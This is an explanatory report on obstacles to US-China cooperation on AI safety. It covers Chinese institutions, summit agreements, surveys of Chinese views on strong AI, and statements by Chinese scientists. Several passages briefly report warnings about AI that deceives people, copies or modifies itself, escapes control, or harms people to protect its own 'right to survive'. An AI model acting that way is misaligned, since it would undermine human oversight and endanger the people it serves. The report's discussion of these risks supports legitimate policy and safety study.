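# International cooperation with China on AI safety: obstacles and proposals

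## What cooperation on AI safety with China would involve

Cooperation with China on AI safety is work that Chinese and foreign scientists, companies and governments do together to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing large-scale accidents or helping people do serious deliberate harm. The United States and China lead AI development, so cooperation depends largely on them, although Britain, France and South Korea have hosted much of the diplomacy. The two countries also compete. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese leaders worry at least as much about falling behind in AI as about its dangers.

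China took part in the main international process from its start. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and identified intentional misuse and unintended problems of control as sources of danger in the most advanced models. They also promised to support an inclusive international network of safety research. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, pointed out that the declaration did not bind its signatories to anything new. He added that Chinese officials also signed because they feared other countries would write the rules without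 them.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual tasks a human can. Chinese texts also call it "general AI". Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans in all intellectual abilities.

Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because President Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House fact sheet on his September summit with Xi Jinping, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The official Chinese list of the summit's results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according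 to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. An "SI incident" in a US document from late 2026 therefore means any kind of AI incident.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Brain-inspired AI is based on how brains work. It ranges from spiking neural networks, whose units send short pulses as nerve cells do, to models of whole brain regions.

### One word for safety and security

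In English, "safety" usually concerns accidents and "security" deliberate harm. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. It is also the second half of the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity", as DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, explained in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). When a Chinese official speaks of AI *anquan*, a listener cannot tell from the word alone whether the official is worried about a model escaping human control or a chatbot criticising the Communist Party.

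Official documents use *anquan* in both ways. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a gathering that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appears in a subsection on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and Sheehan concluded from this that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. They dealt with online content elsewhere in the document. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's main internet regulator, used the term quite differently in the AI *anquan* standards it released in March 2025. Under those standards, which China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined, a developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values".

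Analysts disagree in the same way about Chinese companies' promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw this as a sign that leading developers in both countries agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the CAC standards, which include political priorities. He then asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two gave official talking points without naming any programmes. His evidence shows that Chinese companies comply with censorship, which they must do to release a model in China. It reveals little about whether their engineers also worry about losing control of a model, so Singer and Colville could both be right.

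Some experts have tried to clear up confusion over terms by writing definitions. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI in national security. According to Brookings (2025), the participants found early on that they couldn't understand each other precisely without shared definitions. They published a glossary in August 2024, but the work is slow. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions for only nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

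### Who is who in China

China splits responsibility for AI safety among government bodies, several of which compete for the lead. Companies must file models with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and it decides which ones may reach the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, that tests models and leads an industry alliance. The Ministry of Science and Technology sent its vice minister to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international AI governance. A foreign government that wants to talk about AI safety therefore has to work out which of these bodies can carry out an agreement.

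Much of the technical work happens in state-backed research institutions. The Institute of Automation in Beijing, part of the national Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on AI, including brain-inspired AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) develops advanced models and has hosted discussions of AI safety with foreign speakers at its yearly conference. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a US think tank's survey of possible partners for Western institutes, rates these discussions as BAAI's most significant contribution to safety. The survey points to Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and testing. The laboratory has built tests for whether a model will help a user with biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

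Tsinghua University matters as much for its people as for its research. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, teaches there, as does Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance when it wrote in 2021 that AI must always remain under human control. Such academics sit on government advisory bodies, and Sheehan judges that senior scientists in China often have more influence on policy than their American peers, while Chinese executives are less eager to shape public debate. A foreign scientist who persuades Yao or Xue may therefore reach officials whom a foreign company would not. Since February 2025, Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and five other institutions have also made up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

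China's leading AI companies include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge from a summit in Seoul. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, though compliance was also uneven among signatories outside China.

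Concordia AI, a Beijing group led by Brian Tse and independent of the state and AI companies, follows Chinese safety work for foreign readers and brings the two sides together. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an interview with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, is a good introduction to the group's outlook. In 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. Concordia AI's mission gives it a reason to notice people in China who favour dialogue, so its newsletters may give their views extra weight.

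### Four degrees of cooperation

Cooperation ranges from exchanging views, the weakest form, through joint research and warning of incidents, to agreed limits with verification, the strongest. Each stronger form requires the parties to expose or give up more.

Exchanging views is the least demanding form of cooperation. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, for example, have met through changes of government in Washington, in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks between private experts only Track 2, and talks that mix the two Track 1.5. The Brookings–Tsinghua meetings are Track 2, so participants can speak freely but cannot commit their governments. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, claims only that such exchanges reduce misunderstanding.

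One example of joint research is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Yao and Xue wrote in October 2023 with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They warned that unchecked development could lead to human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Testing models together would go further than writing such a paper, because each side would have to show the other its methods and perhaps its models. The governments have begun to move toward this. Before the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that their new dialogue would include an exchange of testing methods.

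Incident warning requires a government to tell a rival quickly when something has gone wrong. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents. One reason for the line, according to Xiao, is that a state could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

The most demanding form of cooperation is agreed limits with verification, in which the parties rule out a capability or a use of AI and each has some way to check the other's compliance without having to trust it. In late 2024, the US and Chinese governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. In November 2026, after the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve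 humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this second agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither agreement came with an announced way to check compliance.

### The case for and the case against

Supporters of cooperation argue that harm from AI can cross borders. A pathogen designed with AI or an AI-driven cyberattack can start in one country and spread to the rest, and a commentary from Tsinghua CISS concludes that no country can manage such risks alone. If rules leave out one of the two leading AI powers, its developers can keep building what the rules forbid, and its models could be used abroad. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. Sheehan cites this as a case of rivals cooperating on safety, but noted in 2024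 that AI safety had no such technology to share.

Opponents reply that helping China with safety strengthens a rival, because methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful. They also fear losing secrets. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. And if neither government can check whether the other is keeping a promise, one that keeps it may fall behind one that breaks it. Chinese experts also have reservations. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wrote that China would not accept a passive place in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

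These objections are stronger against some degrees of cooperation than others. The fear of leaking secrets is a strong objection to joint model testing but a much weaker one to an emergency hotline. The problem of unverifiable promises is most serious for agreed limits. Xiao, who favours cooperation, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow projects on risks that both countries plainly share. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are unlikely, but also sees room for narrow technical work.

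### Chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua CISS begin their Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security | Brookings |
| September 2021 | A Chinese science ministry committee calls for AI to remain under human control | Sheehan |
| October 2023 | Senior Chinese and Western scientists hold the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Sheehan |
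| November 2023 | China, the US, 26 other countries and the EU adopt the Bletchley Declaration | UK government |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials discuss AI risks in Geneva | Concordia AI |
| Late 2024 | The two governments agree on human control over nuclear weapons | Concordia AI |
| November 2024 | Ten members open an international network of AI safety institutes, without China | DigiChina |
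| February 2025 | CnAISDA makes its debut around the Paris AI summit | DigiChina |
| July 2025 | China announces its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai | China Media Project |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI | Concordia AI |
| September 2026 | The two governments agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Xinhua |
| November 2026 | Bessent reports an understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions | AsiaOne |

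## The 2021 Chinese survey on strong AI and later surveys

Chinese scientists have more reason to work with foreign colleagues on preventing an AI catastrophe if they think one could happen, but few researchers have published surveys of their views. One such survey is by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation in Beijing who works on brain-inspired AI, and Sun Kang of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), a research group that Zeng founded. In mid-2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, they asked people in China whether "strong AI" was possible, whether humans should develop it and whether it would threaten human existence. They used "strong AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence.

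### Who answered in 2021

In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun describe a 13-question online survey that was open to anyone from 18 May to 14 July 2021. The team shared it on WeChat, China's main messaging app, through personal feeds and groups of friends. Respondents could skip questions. The team discarded 17 invalid questionnaires, leaving 1,032 valid ones.

AI scholars made up 14.15% of the sample and AI technology developers 14.73%, together about 300 people. Other natural scientists made up 27.33%, and scholars in the humanities and social sciences 5.33%. The largest group, 38.47%, reported another profession. Zeng and Sun write that they mainly surveyed students and scholars connected with AI, but about seven in ten respondents were from other fields. Results for all respondents are therefore weak evidence of AI researchers' views.

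The sample also includes 63 people with academic honours, such as fellows of the China Computer Federation. The researchers invited them through that federation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two other professional associations. They report this group's answers separately. Senior scientists in China often advise the government, so this group's views matter disproportionately for cooperation.

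### What respondents thought of strong AI

| View | All respondents | Holders of academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI is achievable | over 76% (AI scholars and developers; other groups similar) | 80.65% |
| Humans should develop it | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| It poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Humans are willing to live in harmony with it | about 69% | 75.81% |
| It can live in harmony with humans | about 69% | 69.35% |

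Most respondents wanted humans to build strong AI, and most also considered it a threat to human existence. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% said yes to both. Their written answers help explain this overlap. Supporters expected strong AI to take over mental and repetitive work and raise productivity, while the most frequent worry was that humans would be unable to control it. Someone who holds both views has good reason to support research on controlling strong AI but little reason to support a ban.

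The question about existential risk did not ask how likely the danger was. A respondent who gave it a 1% chance and one who thought it nearly certain could both answer yes, so the 68% doesn't measure how alarmed respondents were. The honoured group's higher figure doesn't mean much either, because it corresponds to 44 people out of 61, about two more than the full sample's rate would have produced.

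Opinions varied somewhat by field. People outside AI were more likely than those in it to see an existential risk. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences supported development least, with 63.64% in favour (about 35 of 55 people). AI researchers and other scientists were more likely than the rest to say that strong AI would never arrive. Some sceptics in the honoured group argued that computers rely only on mathematical logic, while others argued that scientists know too little about human intelligence to reproduce it.

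Zeng and Sun also report how far the honoured group expected "autonomous AI" to get by 2030, measured against animals. They defined the term as AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment. The percentages fit 62 answers. Seventeen people (27.42%) expected no autonomous AI before 2030 and four (6.45%) thought it impossible. Thirteen (20.97%) expected the level of a fruit fly at most and ten (16.13%) that of a rat. Marmosets, zebrafish and the roundworm *C. elegans* got five votes each (8.06%). Only three people (4.84%) thought AI could reach human level by then, although most of these senior scientists saw a danger in strong AI.

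### Do Chinese researchers expect strong AI later than others?

Zeng and Sun suggest that Chinese scholars might expect strong AI somewhat later than the experts surveyed by Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher. Zeng and Sun's respondents chose from a range of dates, the last of which was "after 2120". Zeng and Sun added up the responses for every date, including the last, and got 89.08% of all respondents and 87.88% of AI scholars and developers. They compared these totals with Walsh's result, which they summarised as 90% of AI experts expecting strong AI around 2109 and 90% of robotics experts around 2118.

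The comparison doesn't work, because "after 2120" has no end date. The 89.08% total is the share of respondents who expected strong AI at any time, so it would be the same whether they had all picked 2030 or "after 2120". The remaining 10.92% presumably answered "never". Since fewer than 90% of respondents named a date, there is no year by which 90% of them expected strong AI.

Walsh instead asked experts for the year by which human-level AI would have reached a given probability. The median AI expert gave 2061 for a 50% chance and the median roboticist gave 2065, so 2109 and 2118 are evidently the years for a 90% chance. A fair comparison would at least have required the share of Zeng and Sun's respondents who chose a date before about 2110, excluding the open-ended answer. Zeng and Sun mention that 2050 was the most popular choice and "after 2120" the second most popular. Their respondents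 therefore don't seem to expect strong AI unusually late, though the most popular answer is not necessarily the median.

Corvino and Li (2024) repeated the mistake and made it larger in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, writing that around 90% of Zeng and Sun's participants believed strong AI would appear only after 2120. That figure cannot be right. If more participants chose 2050 than "after 2120", and the two answers together made up no more than 89.08%, then fewer than 45% can have chosen "after 2120".

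When researchers from different regions answer the same survey question, the result is the opposite. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied. They were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that Asian respondents gave it a 50% chance within 30 years and North Americans within 74. In the two countries with the most respondents, the median was 28 years for China (around 2044) and 76 for the United States (around 2092).

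In that survey, "Chinese" means the respondent took an undergraduate degree in China. Many Asian respondents were studying or working elsewhere by the time of the survey, so the figure describes researchers trained in China, including those who had left. The gap also depends on the question. Asian and North American respondents gave almost the same estimate for when AI could drive a truck (10.2 and 10.6 years), but their estimates for the automation of all human jobs were 64 years apart.

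Later editions found a smaller gap in the same direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023, the second with 2,778 respondents. In both years, as in 2016, researchers with an Asian undergraduate education expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those educated in North America. In 2023 their forecast was 11 years earlier than that of all other respondents combined. They also gave a higher median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, 10% against 5% for North Americans and Europeans. This comparison groups China with the rest of Asia, so it can't show whether the forecasts of Chinese-trained researchers still differ from those of Americans as much as they did in 2016.

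The wording of a question can shift answers more than the respondents' region does. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a fixed probability, and the other half for its probability by a fixed year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Zeng and Sun used neither form, so a difference of a decade or two between their results and those of a foreign survey could come entirely from the questionnaire.

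The evidence therefore suggests that researchers trained in China expect human-level AI earlier than their American colleagues do. There is much less evidence about researchers who stayed in China. A foreign negotiator who assumes that Chinese scientists think the problem is a century away is relying on an arithmetical error.

### The poll on pausing large AI experiments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter that called on AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Zeng signed both this letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that works on the risks of superintelligence.

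Zeng and colleagues at CLAI and at CAIEG, his research centre on AI ethics, then asked people in China what they thought of the proposal. By 4 April 2023 they had 566 anonymous answers to an online questionnaire. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that 27.39% supported the pause and another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models, while 30.57% opposed a pause and 29.51% did not believe it would work. Some opponents thought the benefits of large models outweighed the harms, and others called the letter a show.

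In response to a second question, 90.81% of respondents said that a framework for ethics, safety and governance should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Among those who worked on large models themselves, 81.43% agreed, even though 45.71% of them opposed the pause.

Zeng had signed the letter and may have polled people who already agreed with him, but any such bias had little effect, because two thirds of respondents declined to support a pause. The result on mandatory frameworks calls for more caution because the question mentioned no particular rule or drawbacks. China had also been regulating AI since 2021, so respondents could say yes without giving anything up or departing from official policy. The poll does suggest that Chinese AI workers would resist a foreign proposal for safety requirements less than a proposal to stop.

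### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Between 18 and 20 April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. The students were a group with less expertise but possibly more future influence. Corvino and Li recruited them through "Treehole", online platforms open only to current students of each university, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80).

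Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate it. More students opposed a six-month worldwide pause (43.29%) than supported it (35.16%). Support for the pause was close to the level CLAI had found a year before.

In the question closest to international cooperation, students responded to the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Of the students, 60.7% disagreed and 25.68% agreed. Corvino and Li take this to mean that 61% consider cooperation necessary for safe AI. That is the natural reading, although a student who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed. Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, but that would have lowered the share who disagreed, so it cannot explain the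 majority. The question did not cover what students would be willing to concede for cooperation. A student could want the two governments to talk and still object to showing American testers a Chinese model.

Only 17.32% of the students were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.71% were not, whereas 68.41% of Zeng and Sun's 2021 sample saw an existential risk. The two questions differ too much for this to show a fall in concern. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, so their respondents had to imagine that it existed. Corvino and Li asked about AI in general, and only half of their students thought it would ever be more intelligent than humans. Corvino and Li also asked how worried the students were, and people can believe in a risk without worrying about it.

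The students' rankings were also mixed. They ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

Corvino and Li conclude that elite Chinese students are less worried about the existential threat from AI than people in Europe and the United States. They point to a YouGov poll in which 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. But in a survey they also cite, by the US research group Rethink Priorities, 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about the effects of AI on their daily lives, compared with 49% of the Chinese students. All these comparisons are also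 between students at two elite universities and the whole adult population of another country, so a survey of students at Harvard and MIT would have been a better match.

Polls of ordinary citizens confirm the optimism about benefits. A KPMG survey of 47 countries, cited in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, found that 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. People can be optimistic about AI and still want safeguards, as the students' answers on regulation show.

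### Sampling, translation and candour

Anyone who saw the link could answer Zeng and Sun's survey. They had no list of people to sample from, so nobody knows how many saw the link and did not respond. Contacts of a scientist who works on AI ethics probably think about these questions more than most people do, which may have raised the share who saw a risk. Grace and colleagues could check for such effects in 2023 because they had emailed 18,459 working addresses. Fifteen per cent replied, and by comparing samples of people who did and did not reply, the team found that researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

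Small sample sizes are another problem. Even if the 61 honoured scientists who answered the question on existential risk had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. None of the three Chinese surveys was designed to sample government officials or the heads of AI companies, who would have to carry out an agreement.

Corvino and Li found that they could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used a common Chinese phrase for "frontier AI". "Strong AI" does not exactly match "high-level machine intelligence". Zeng and Sun's definition of strong AI includes superintelligence and does not mention cost, whereas high-level machine intelligence must also do every task more cheaply than human workers. The CLAI poll's Chinese questionnaire probably used *anquan* for "safety". The word also means "security", so some of the 90.81% who wanted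 mandatory frameworks may have been thinking of national security or harmful content.

**Candour.** People in China may hesitate to give answers that the authorities would dislike. Corvino and Li kept the responses anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li identify the questions on government regulation and US-China cooperation as the politically sensitive ones, and the majority agreed with Beijing's position on both. They add that support for regulation is also high in the United States, so fear is less needed to explain the Chinese figure. More than a quarter of the students ranked surveillance or loss of privacy as the top AI risk, an unlikely answer from people trying to please the state, though some may have been thinking of companies. There is no similar check on the 61% figure for cooperation, which may reflect sincere belief, the official line,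 or both.

### What has changed since 2021

Experts' forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two. Zeng and Sun collected their answers in 2021, before these releases, when they say few people were discussing strong AI or AGI. They consider this an advantage because respondents gave their original thoughts, but it also means that many had barely considered the subject.

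The honoured group's forecasts are hard to check because they use a scale that runs from roundworms to humans. That scale suits a researcher who models brains, but it is hard to place a language model on it. Language models can write software, which no rat can do, but most robots cope with an unfamiliar building worse than a rat does. Even in 2030 it will be difficult to say which of the 62 were right. Recent forecasters use measures that are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will succeed four times in five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

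The newer expert surveys add little information about China. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of the field, lists four major surveys or survey series, none of which is a survey of Chinese researchers. It also warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

The 2021 figures show only that a large group of Chinese respondents, including dozens of senior scientists, already accepted before the current generation of models that strong AI could endanger humanity. They don't show whether researchers in China have since come to expect strong AI sooner, as researchers elsewhere did, or whether the respondents who saw a danger in hypothetical strong AI also see one in the models that Chinese companies now sell. A new edition of the AI Impacts survey could answer the first question with little extra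 work if it reported China separately, as the 2016 edition did, and recorded where respondents work as well as where they studied.

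## What leading Chinese scientists say about general AI and its risks

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* describes Chinese articles and speeches on the subject dating back to 2015. It also quotes Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defence think tank, who told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. One genuine statement is enough to disprove a claim that nobody in China discusses a danger. A collection of public statements also shows who holds a view and how they explain it but, unlike a survey, it can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

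### Two collections with different conclusions

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered statements from both countries. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for general AI, then for terms suggested by the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment" (of AI with human goals). They favoured statements by officials and the academics who advise them, and Durgin translated those that had no English version. For the United States, they concentrated on policymakers and experts who had testified to government bodies. They sorted the quotations into Chinese, American and joint statements, and by whether they concerned safety or international cooperation.

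Wasil and Durgin found experts in both China and the United States who worried about AGI, about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves itself ever faster, and about systems that escape human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, warned that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive". China's national committee for cybersecurity standards told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also told them in the same document to suspend users who enter three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row. Wasil and Durgin list this concern with content as a difference between the Chinese and American statements.

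The Chinese and US governments both wanted international cooperation, but they seem to have had different partners in mind. In 2023 China called for an international AI institution under the United Nations, open to every country. A US Senate bill called for coalitions of "like-minded countries", which is unlikely to include China. The US AI Safety Institute, however, hoped for an "inclusive" network.

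Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are, so a Chinese scientist who dismissed the whole subject would not appear. Their list of Chinese statements on safety has only seven quotations, three of them from the standards committee's document. They quote four Chinese scientists by name, all from a Concordia AI website. MIRI's collection, published two years later, used the same website for one of its quotations from Zeng Yi. When the same scientist appears in several English-language collections, one Concordia AI interview may be the source for all of them.

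*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined whether China was willing to accept general AI. It used the term loosely, for software that works on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether or not the software matches a human. It quoted eleven scientists and argued that China's research establishment welcomes general AI and is working toward it. Xu Bo, director of the Institute of Automation, called general AI a long-standing dream of the technology world. Gao Wen of Peking University said AI was at a critical stage on the way to strong AI.

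Some of the quotations don't show that the scientists welcome general AI. Tan Tieniu, a former deputy head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, forecast general AI without endorsing it when he called the step from narrow to general AI an inevitable trend and a major challenge. Tse (2019) used nearly the same words in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, but only to show that people in China were starting to discuss AGI.

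Both collections quote Zeng. Wasil and Durgin quote his warning that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. Hannas and colleagues quote his view that some general ability could make an AI system more robust, because narrow systems fail when something unexpected happens. He could hold both views. Most respondents to his 2021 survey also wanted strong AI and saw a danger in it, so someone looking for quotations that express only one of these attitudes will find many.

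### How to weigh a public statement

Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Communist Party policy in public, and some repeat messages that officials have given them. But Logogram argues that experts have considerable freedom to speak about their own field where the leadership has not settled on a position. So a scientist who wrote about uncontrollable AI in 2015 was probably giving his own opinion, while one who does so after Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on loss of control may only be following the leadership, although his warning is then better evidence of official policy.

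Most of the statements that Logogram examined were in Chinese, and many came from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so their main purpose was probably not to persuade foreigners that China cares about safety. Officials' remarks to one another are even better evidence of concern about safety. In early 2026, according to The New York Times, Xi told a meeting of Party leaders, who would have to act on his words, that China must not let AI "spiral out of control".

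Translation can obscure Chinese scientists' warnings about AI. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram believes he more likely means a system with lasting goals of its own, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan, which is close to what Western researchers worry about. An English reader might instead think he fears machines with feelings.

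A speaker's position indicates whether anyone in government is likely to listen, and it may give the speaker a motive. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he gains when people worry about AI security. The best evidence that a speaker is serious is a commitment of resources, such as putting a laboratory's money and staff into safety research. Several of the scientists below run institutions that could do this.

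### What six scientists expect and want

Zhou Zhihua, one of China's leading machine-learning researchers, took the most restrictive position of the six. Tse quoted him in January 2019 as saying that the arrival of strong AI would probably be humanity's greatest survival crisis. Zhou concluded that researchers who truly believe they will succeed "should not touch strong AI". He gave no date for its arrival and asked for restraint by scientists, not for a law or a treaty. The remark is more than seven years old and predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

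Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University told Jin (2025) in July 2025 that AGI was arriving faster than he had anticipated, though *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* gives no year for its arrival. His main argument for stronger safety governance is that computer scientists can often prove what a traditional algorithm will do but have no such guarantees for AI. A month earlier he had warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough. In December 2025, according to the South China Morning Post, he called for safety standards for embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. His entry on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website lists three joint statements he has signed with Western scientists.

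Zeng Yi is blunter than Yao about extinction. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could wipe out humankind in either the short or the long term. He added that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said scientists still had no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he does not treat a ban as the final goal. His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, move from preventing risks to what he calls "optimizing symbiosis" between humans and AI. He has also argued that a superintelligence would have little reason to be kind to humans if humans are unkind to other forms of life. Negotiators would struggle to turn that idea into a rule that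 specifies what developers should do, as a pause or a red line does.

Since 2015, Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has written about machines that surpass the human brain. He thought then that people would know by 2025 whether such machines were possible. His forecasts for AGI have stayed close to 2045. After Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed an open letter on AI, he predicted that AGI would arrive in 15 to 30 years, and in 2024 he said that AI would be able to do anything humans can within 20 years.

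His views on what to do have been less consistent. Hannas and colleagues call him an outspoken advocate of superintelligence and report his view that human limitations should not restrict innovation. Yet in 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI, apparently the Peking University paper that Wasil and Durgin quote, and in 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause. By mid-2025 he was comparing capability to a spear and safety to a shield, and recommending stronger shields rather than a blunter spear.

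The 2021 paper does not explain how to build such a shield. Huang and his co-authors recommended evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AGI human values. In the next paragraph they called this extremely difficult and said that only a simulation of the whole human brain would work. Huang has also said that the world should invest as much in dealing with risks as in development, but according to Logogram, BAAI has not become a major producer of safety research.

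Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more to act on his words. When he headed AI research at the online retailer JD.com, he said that there was no timetable for AGI and that seven technical problems had to be solved first. He now argues for an "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Because the two have no common unit, the law is more useful as an argument for spending more on safety than as a test that a model could pass or fail.

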